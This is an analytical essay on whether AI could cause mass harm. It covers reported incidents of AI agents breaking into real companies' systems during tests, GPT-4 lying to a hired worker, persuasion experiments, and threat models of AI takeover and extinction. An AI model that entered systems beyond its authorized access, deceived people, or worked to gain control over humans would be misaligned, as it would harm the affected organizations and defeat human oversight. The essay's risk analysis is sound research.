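These tests were easier than most real attacks. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. Because the model was given access, the results are good evidence about what a model can do inside a weak network, but not about whether it could break into one.

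### AI agents in other people's systems

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI later said its agents had compromised at least four systems, according to *Rogue AI agent hit at least four targets* (Gibson, 2026). The breach of Hugging Face was the most severe.

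Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems.

Two more cases followed in October. On the 20th, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the institute behind the FrontierMath problems, and tried to get confidential information, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The research company Trajectory Labs had deliberately given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. On the 25th, an AI hacking tool that a security researcher was testing entered the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult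 a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), the tool copied customers' names, contact details and messages, and WorkOS noticed only on 30 October. The researcher called the intrusion an accident and reported deleting the data.

These agents got into real systems without a person planning the break-in, which AISI's tests could not show. But the people running them had supplied their computers and internet connections. At WorkOS, the company's security mistakes also helped.

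The public record is probably incomplete. The security company Manifold has counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them and fully explained the cause in only 24 percent of cases.

Sceptics think people exaggerate the danger. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes. This is some evidence that such models can't easily cause a catastrophe, but it would be stronger if many people with access to GPT-5.5 had tried to cause one.

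### Physical damage

None of these incidents is known to have damaged anything physical. The known harm was unauthorised access, stolen data and the work of cleaning up.

Hackers have caused physical damage in 2026, but no one has publicly attributed the attacks to AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas power plant for four days. Most of the American water systems were small and badly protected, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), so the attackers may not have needed AI.

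The closest case is an October cyberattack on more than 700 businesses in France, which caused fires, shut down refrigeration and spoiled food, according to ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*. Investigators blame hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They found possible connections between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, and one Israeli expert believes AI helped the attackers learn how to disrupt industrial cooling. But nobody has proved that an AI model took part in the attack itself.

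AI agents took part in a hacking campaign in July that reached government systems and at least seven energy companies. CBINEWS reports that the attackers stole data and credentials, but doesn't mention any damage to equipment. In another case, attackers used Claude to look for a way into the controls of a Mexican water utility, but failed to reach them.

Laboratory tests suggest that physical damage is possible. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built a copy of a factory's network, with real industrial equipment, and set AI models eight goals. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight. In one run a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, and in another a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. However, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that people approved every action that could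 have a physical effect, and that Booz Allen chose the goals and did not name the models. Until someone else has repeated the results, we can't assume that they apply to other factories.

Another company, Frenos, tested only planning. It asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, using information it supplied. The three best produced workable plans in about 90 percent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the model did not have. People arguing about superintelligence can easily make the second mistake too, because an otherwise excellent plan can depend on a first step that nobody will let the planner take.

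### Money

Money can buy tools, computing power and labour. To use it, a system needs an account or a digital wallet, a source of income and people willing to sell.

Grace expects that AI systems will generally not receive wages, because they don't need to be paid to work and people will probably own them. Their owners would keep the income. She allows that a system could still gain a little influence without pay. For example, one that writes advertisements might satisfy the customer and also slip in something that serves its own goals.

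Early attempts to let AI run a business went badly. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold goods below cost, gave discounts and lost money. Later versions did better, and today's models are much more capable, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about what AI can earn now.

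A system can also receive gifts. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot that posted on social media. But the chatbot's human creator controlled the money, so the gift gave the software very little power.

An AI system that stole money would not need an employer or a donor. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. An AI system equally good at hacking might do the same, and it would not need a bank's permission to hold the money. The North Korean hackers still had to hide where the cryptocurrency came from before they could spend much of it, because exchanges and police were tracking it.

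Even a system with a lot of money can't buy everything. Enriched uranium isn't sold to the public, and many suppliers of dangerous materials check who their customers are. Money would help most with ordinary goods, or with sellers who don't check.

### Persuasion

A system without a body might persuade people to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human experts in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect against a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic.

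| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

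The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conditions with more factual claims per conversation were also more persuasive, and false claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as true ones. So the experiments support the volume of writing as an explanation for the AI's persuasiveness better than they support greater intelligence. Even so, an AI that only matches the best debaters at human speed is already an expert persuader, and nobody would limit it to that speed outside a laboratory.

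In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished. This fading matters much more to someone who wants to win an election next year than to someone who needs a person to make a single transfer or open a door today.

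The researchers paid the participants, who had volunteered, to read and reply. Outside a study, a system needs a way to contact people, keep their attention, and reach someone who can carry out the task. Moving a stranger's opinion about a policy by 13 points is much easier than persuading an officer to break the rules for handling a weapon.

Persuasion is better for finding helpers than for getting past particular guards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 1 percent chance of persuading any given person to help. If it contacts a million people, it can expect 10,000 helpers. If it needs two particular officers, and each decides independently, its chance of persuading both is one in 10,000. Military rules that require two people to agree before anyone can use a nuclear weapon reduce risk in the same way.

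### Hired and deceived people

People may help an agent without sharing its goals, because they want the money or don't know what they are helping with. Most workers at Oak Ridge, which enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, learned what they had been making only when the government announced it. The government could divide up the work and keep its purpose secret because it had enormous sums of money and the workers trusted it.

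A deceived helper can also kill. In 2017 two women put a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Both said they thought it was a prank for a television show. The people who recruited them met them in person and had the nerve agent, which is very hard to obtain.

AI has deceived people on a much smaller scale. In 2023, testers working with OpenAI asked GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep computer programs out of websites. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The test showed that the model could invent a useful lie, but it didn't show that the model could hire someone by itself, because people operated the website on its behalf.

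Criminals have used AI to imitate people their victims trust. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. The employee had the authority to make payments, so the criminals only had to gain the employee's trust.

Using people is risky, because each of them might become suspicious and tell someone. If a plan needs 20 people and each has a 90 percent chance of noticing nothing, the chance that nobody notices anything is about 12 percent. Better planning could reduce the number of people or make the tasks look more innocent. But some jobs, such as producing a large quantity of a weapon, are hard to divide into tasks that all look harmless.

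### Robots

Robots could replace some of those people, but a system would need enough of them, a way to control them, and the electricity and maintenance to keep them running. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, roughly one for every 1,800 people, and most are arms fixed in place in factories.

In a 2025 trial called Project Fetch, Anthropic divided eight employees without robotics experience into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. With only one team in each condition, some of the difference may reflect who was on which team. The trial also didn't test how well AI can use a robot on its own.

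In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench trial, models controlled a robot themselves, directing a vacuum cleaner through the tasks involved in delivering butter in an office. The best model scored 40 percent, while humans averaged 95 percent. The tasks required no delicate movements, so the robot's hardware doesn't explain the gap. The models had trouble planning routes and understanding what people around them wanted. These models are now more than a year old, so the trial can't show how well current ones would do.

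Booz Allen's robotic arm is more recent evidence, but moving an arm is much easier than doing useful work with it. Destruction may take less skill than useful work. A machine that can't load a dishwasher could crash into something, and armies already use large numbers of small drones that carry explosives. But someone still has to build, arm and launch those drones, or give a system the authority to do so.

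### Authority that people hand over

A system with almost no intelligence can do a lot of harm if it controls physical equipment. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a simple automatic system on each plane relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had connected the system to the controls and made it hard for the pilots to overrule.

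This route works only if people give a system authority and do not take it back in time. They might do so because it is convenient, because the system makes better decisions than they do, or because they sympathize with it. Grace imagines very persuasive AI systems that claim to be a suffering, oppressed minority, and a constant risk that people will respond by willingly giving them power.

But people can also refuse. In one future Grace describes, AI systems can't own property, vote or earn money, and almost everyone treats them with suspicion. She argues that if nobody can verify what a system values or how it will behave, using it is risky even if it is perfectly reliable, so an employer might prefer a less capable worker or a simpler program that a person supervises. She also knows of no reason to think that an agent with more intelligence but less of everything else would eventually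 gain the advantage.

The main reply is that competition would push people to give AI systems the means to act anyway. An AI assistant that can't send messages, spend money or change files is less useful than one that can. If one company gives its systems these permissions and becomes faster and cheaper, its competitors have to follow or lose customers. A reader who replied to Grace argued similarly that AI would need to be only slightly better than people for rival countries to feel they needed it too.

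This is a good reason to expect AI systems to get many permissions, but not necessarily the dangerous ones. A company can let an agent order stationery without letting it order toxic chemicals, and customers don't reward a bank for letting software move unlimited sums without human review. Armies are a more worrying case, because in a fast-moving war the side that waits for human approval may lose. Small permissions can also add up. A system with access to a company's email, payments and suppliers may be able to do things nobody intended when they approved each permission separately.

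### What an internet connection allows

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a superintelligence would need very little help from anyone. He argues that with only an internet connection, it could find unknown security flaws and break into any system it chose, or make a lot of money. It could also hold millions of charming, personal phone conversations at once, or do every remote job in the world. He adds that existing robot bodies could do most physical jobs if they had better software.

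The scale he describes would be new. A million conversations of 14 minutes each add up to about 27 years of talking, and a system with enough computers could hold them all at once and finish in a quarter of an hour. It could also combine the routes, using stolen money to hire people who operate machines. Grace's argument about wages and rights is much weaker when applied to an agent that can steal the money and pretend to be human.

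His opponent in that debate replied that spam filters already stop most mass messages, that websites limit how many requests they accept, and that these defences will also use AI by the time a superintelligence exists. The agents that reached WorkOS and Hugging Face show that such barriers sometimes fail even against systems much weaker than a superintelligence. But if an attacker calls a million people, any of them can report it.

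A fraud scheme run by humans has already partly tested the claim about remote jobs. North Korean computer specialists have used false identities to pose as Americans and get remote jobs at American companies. In one case that ended in a prison sentence in 2025, they had worked for more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. Employers can evidently fail to notice who is doing the work. The scheme still depended on a woman in Arizona, who received the employers' laptops and kept them running in her home.

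## Cheaper destruction, defence, and whether anything could kill everyone

An AI system without a body needs people to act for it, and they are easiest to find if they come to the system themselves. Someone who already wants to do great harm has a body, a legal identity and perhaps money, and may lack only knowledge. A system could supply that knowledge without having any aims of its own or authority over anything.

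This possibility leads to a different version of the argument. Greater intelligence could increase destructive capacity by making enormous harm cheaper to cause, or by reducing the number and skill of the people needed to cause it, even if the worst harm anyone could do stayed the same.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If someone does, people won't be able to un-invent the technology.

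Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only common materials that anyone could buy. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea, and before long any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. Governments might have tried to ban the materials, which would have meant giving up much of modern life.

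Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

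Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, so the hypothesis could be true even if nothing could cause human extinction. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

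A technology can make the world vulnerable by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could produce a biological agent that killed billions in a year's work, civilization would probably last only a few years, because a single team would be enough to destroy it.

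The number of people able to use a weapon matters so much because very few of them would want to. If each of N capable people has a probability p of trying, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that one person in ten million would use a weapon able to kill billions (the figures are invented). If a thousand people have the necessary skill, the chance that at least one of them would use the weapon is about 0.01 percent. If ten million people have the skill, the chance is about 63 percent, and if a hundred million have it, an attempt is almost certain. The weapon is equally destructive in all three cases, so an AI system could make an unlikely attempt almost certain just by teaching people to use it.

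Technology can create a vulnerability by making weapons easier to use, but Bostrom also considers inventions that give powerful states a stronger reason to attack. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. A reliable way to track submarines would have removed that protection without making any warhead deadlier. An AI system that was good at analysing sensor data might therefore increase the danger of nuclear war even if nobody asked it to design a weapon.

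The urn is misleading in one respect, because whether a ball is black can depend on which balls people drew earlier. A new disease is much less dangerous to a society that already knows how to make a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom allows for this in describing vulnerabilities that open and later close, once affordable protection exists. But speeding up invention in general doesn't guarantee that the protection comes first.

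### Recipes for ruin

In *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) calls the most extreme kind of black ball a "recipe for ruin". This is a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than about 90 percent of it. No such recipe is known, but Nielsen worries that one may exist and that a superintelligence would find it.

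Most of Nielsen's argument rests on the claim that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. People will want AI systems that are very good at finding useful truths, and he expects such systems to uncover closely related dangerous truths as well.

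He accepts the objection that this worry is about scientific ingenuity rather than AI in particular. But a superintelligence might quickly find recipes that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. He also doubts that raising human intelligence through genetic engineering or brain implants would make people safer from AI, because enhanced humans could make the same dangerous discoveries.

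Quantum mechanics is good evidence that understanding is dual use, but it does little to show that understanding makes destruction easy. The theory has been widely taught from textbooks for generations, yet no terrorist group is believed to have had a nuclear weapon. Nielsen himself describes how remarks by Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for homemade bombs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built one, perhaps because nobody outside a government could get the fuel.

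Whether a cheap recipe for ruin exists depends on physics and biology, so it can't be settled by a theory of intelligence. If none exists, even a perfect inventor can't find one. That nobody has found one yet is only mildly reassuring, because biologists have been able to alter organisms deliberately for only about fifty years, and a civilization that had found one might not have survived to consider the question.

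Mirror bacteria, one candidate, show that people can sometimes recognize a danger before anyone has created it. The molecules of these hypothetical organisms would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them. According to Nielsen, many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life recently published a joint warning in *Science* and gave up the work. An intelligent system might be better at spotting such dangers early, but only people willing to listen to its warnings would stop.

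AI companies try to keep dangerous knowledge from the wrong people by training their models to refuse requests for it. Nielsen expects this to work for a while and then fail, because armies and groups that publish their models will draw the line between safe and dangerous questions in different places, and because others can undo the training. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a published model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars. This is a strong objection to relying on refusals in models that anyone can download, but a weaker one for models that stay on a company's own computers, where the company can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

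### Aum Shinrikyo and apocalyptic competence

A common reply to Bostrom and Nielsen is that hardly anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen answers with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. By his account, it began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and in their twenties and thirties. Its leaders predicted that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would destroy most of humanity in 1997 and that their followers would survive. After failing to win political power in 1990, they decided to cause the apocalypse themselves.

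The cult started programmes to make chemical and biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia, where it looked for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. That figure is a count of lethal doses, so it assumes that every dose would reach a different person, much as Dupuy's lethality index assumed a crowd standing shoulder to shoulder.

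Aum had the motive, the money and a lot of poison, but killed several orders of magnitude fewer people than its stocks could in theory have. Nielsen concludes that groups with apocalyptic aims have mostly lacked competence, and that AI might make competence much more available. If the missing competence was technical, a good adviser could have supplied much of it.

But some of Aum's failures were not technical. A patient adviser might have told its impatient leaders to slow down, and they might have ignored the advice. More generally, the traits that make someone want to destroy the world may also make them bad at long projects. The calculation above assumed that motive and skill are independent. If the people with the motive are also the least able to follow good advice, greater access to advice will raise the risk by less than calculated. Aum is only one case, so it can't show how strong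 this effect is, and it is a worrying case because its members were unusually capable.

### Developers' weapons thresholds

Some AI companies publish thresholds for how much their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reaches "High" if it could give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The lower level mainly concerns how much skill an attacker needs, while the higher one could also involve worse weapons than any that exist.

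In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic began to protect their strongest models as if they had reached the lower level, because neither company could rule it out. Anthropic went further in June 2026, writing in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

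If Anthropic is right, AI already makes known kinds of weapon easier to develop, but so far mainly for groups that have money, equipment and staff. That falls short of a recipe for ruin, which one person could follow cheaply. The randomized trial by Hong and colleagues also found no clear benefit for beginners in the laboratory, though it used older models. Anthropic's evidence has weaknesses too. The company rates its own products, largely by testing the models' answers rather than what people do with them, and it may prefer caution to accuracy when it cannot measure the danger directly.

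### Finding flaws before an attacker does

An AI system that helps attackers can usually help defenders too. It can look for weak points in software, detect disease outbreaks earlier or speed up vaccine development. Governments and large companies also have far more money and computing power than a cult does. The sceptical response Nielsen calls the best is that people have normally dealt with dangerous inventions as problems appeared, and will have superintelligent help next time.

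The offence-defence balance is how costly it is to attack compared with how costly it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender both search a computer system for flaws. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

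S = A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. The table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

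As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first. When each side finds only a few, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it discovers. Once both sides find more than half, further improvement leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. Even an attacker who spends far more and finds all 100 flaws can use only ten if the defender has found and fixed the other 90.

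Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In an article for War on the Rocks, they suggest it can help predict how the balance will shift in many areas. The pattern occurs only if the number of places to attack is limited and a defender who covers a place has the advantage there. They found the same pattern in a model of armies that defend a border, but think missile defence is unlikely to meet these conditions.

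The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. But programmers add flaws whenever they write new code, and may add them faster with AI. Two sides that use similar AI tools will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automated searching is ambiguous. In the long term it should favour defenders, provided that they find most of their systems' flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

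Events in 2026 fit the model fairly well. Early in the year, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the web browser Firefox, and within two weeks it found 22 security flaws, which the browser's maker, Mozilla, could then repair. When Anthropic asked the model to turn flaws into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. AI was much better at finding flaws, the part of the work defenders need, than at exploiting them, but that gap soon narrowed. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced working attacks 181 times in a similar test. It gave the model first to selected companies that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single new version of Firefox, and argued that defenders could eventually find them all.

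Firefox is an unusually favourable case for defenders because Mozilla has skilled security staff and most copies of the browser update themselves. A small water company may run old software that nobody maintains, and if it never installs the repair for a flaw that an AI system finds, the discovery helps only attackers. Even WorkOS, a technology company, took five days to notice that an AI tool had copied its customers' data. The total number of flaws is also unknown, so nobody can say which row of the table describes the world's software today.

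The model is harder to apply to disease. A software fix can reach millions of computers overnight at almost no cost, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, deliver it and agree to take it. Defenders also have no short list of possible pathogens to work through. General protections such as clean air and good protective equipment work against many pathogens, so defenders don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose.

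### Disputes about the balance

Defenders seem to have kept up with attackers in the past, which is one reason to expect them to keep doing so. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, and points to a graph in which the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend over several centuries. Weapons improved enormously over that time, so if the improvements had steadily favoured attackers, one might expect the death rate to have risen.

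*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, have killed nobody in war since 1945 because states chose not to use them, partly for fear of retaliation. There is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, and fear of retaliation would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large changes look small.

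*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* makes a more basic criticism, that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence because their effect depends on strategy and politics. Defences against ballistic missiles, for example, can make war more likely. A state that could shoot down most of an enemy's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, and the enemy, knowing this, might attack before the defences were ready. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology, where it calls some defensive work very promising. This is plausible, because a vaccine doesn't help an attacker the way a missile shield might, unless the attacker is a state that has secretly vaccinated its own people.

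Nielsen argues that defence may not keep pace with offence, because simple offensive technologies can be very hard to defend against and there is "no intrinsic requirement for symmetry". He also doubts that institutions will have time to adapt. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If an expert could be that wrong a few months before Hiroshima, governments may not recognize the next sudden advance until after someone has used it.

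His point about symmetry is right, but it doesn't show that attackers will have the advantage, and nothing else guarantees that they will. Which side has the advantage may differ between technologies, and in software it may change as tools improve.

Defenders also need to stop some kinds of attack more reliably than others. They can tolerate a few successful attacks on software each year, so lowering the average number helps, but even one successful attack with a weapon that could kill billions would be intolerable. In the earlier example, a hundred million capable people would make about ten attempts. If defences had a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Such defences would lower the expected number of catastrophes a hundredfold, but would not make people safe if the same number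 of attempts followed every decade.

### The RAND study of extinction

Extinction is the most demanding test of destructive capacity. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the American research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team examined only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as success.

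The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute this. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

The team thought nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, and they found no plausible way for it to cause extinction. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads could not target everyone directly, and it would have too few to contaminate all usable farmland. Vermeer adds that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

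The researchers took disease more seriously. They thought a pandemic could in principle cause human extinction, but only if the disease reached communities that had isolated themselves or something else killed the people there. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that they could neither determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

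Most of the difficulty in killing everyone lies in killing the last survivors. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000 alive, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. That would add only 0.01 percent to the death toll, but it would mean reaching and killing more than 99 of every 100 people who would have survived the less deadly disease.

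In the climate scenario, ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But the researchers concluded that an actor who deliberately manufactured enough of some far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable reports that they regarded this as a real extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but were unclear about how AI would contribute. Factories would have to produce the gases on a huge scale without anyone stopping them. Extra intelligence might help organize and hide the work, but the capacity to produce the gases comes from industry.

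In every scenario, the team concluded, an AI would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get help and avoid discovery
- the ability to keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it

The objective is a motive, and the other requirements are capacities, of which only persuasion depends mainly on intelligence. Control over physical systems depends on access, and operating without people depends on power stations, spare parts and robots that can do repairs. An AI that killed most of the people who run the electricity grid might lose power before it could kill the rest.

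The RAND team concluded that human extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but the team could not rule it out. Vermeer thinks developers might unintentionally create an AI with all the necessary abilities. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out. "Cannot rule out" is a weak finding because it covers both a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in ten million. The RAND team was sceptical of attempts to put a number on the risk.

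The study also shows that cheap destruction and complete destruction may require very different things. Nielsen's cultist needs a weapon that one person can use once, whereas killing the last isolated communities takes a long campaign by someone who survived the disaster and still has working equipment. A recipe for ruin that killed 90 percent of people might therefore exist even if no cheap recipe could kill everyone. It would leave about 830 million people alive, but the death toll would be roughly six times Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization.

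### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, objected that the RAND team had considered only three ways to kill people. A superintelligence might think of others, and people can't expect to predict the plans of something much more intelligent. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety. But the possibility of an unknown method isn't evidence that one exists, and a superintelligence using a new method would still have to deal with scattered survivors and the loss of human maintenance.

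The group's other objection is stronger. The study treats extinction as something an AI would have to cause while people resisted. Conquerors usually take control first, and need to kill very few people to do so. In 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly nine million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control over humanity could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

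If so, several of the study's obstacles become much smaller. An AI in control would not have to hide its actions, and isolated communities could not wait for it to give up. Before harming anyone, it could also have people build the robots and power stations it needed to survive without human help.

The example of Rotterdam makes taking control look easier than it is. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities. A small number of deaths was enough because the Dutch could see how much force Germany had. An AI would need comparable power over people, through weapons, essential services or human allies. The objection therefore shifts most of the difficulty from killing people to gaining control of them, and the RAND study did not set out to assess how hard gaining control would be.

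Two months later, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) addressed loss of control separately in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They recommend preparing emergency plans, which makes sense only if people could still act when they noticed the problem.

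Whether people would notice the danger in time is disputed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that any path to extinction has checkpoints that would show the danger becoming more pressing. Building a robot workforce or taking over weapons factories would be hard to miss. But people might welcome such changes if the robots were useful and the system running them had shown no sign of hostility. The only warning would then be what the system could do, and people would have to limit its access while it was still working well for them.
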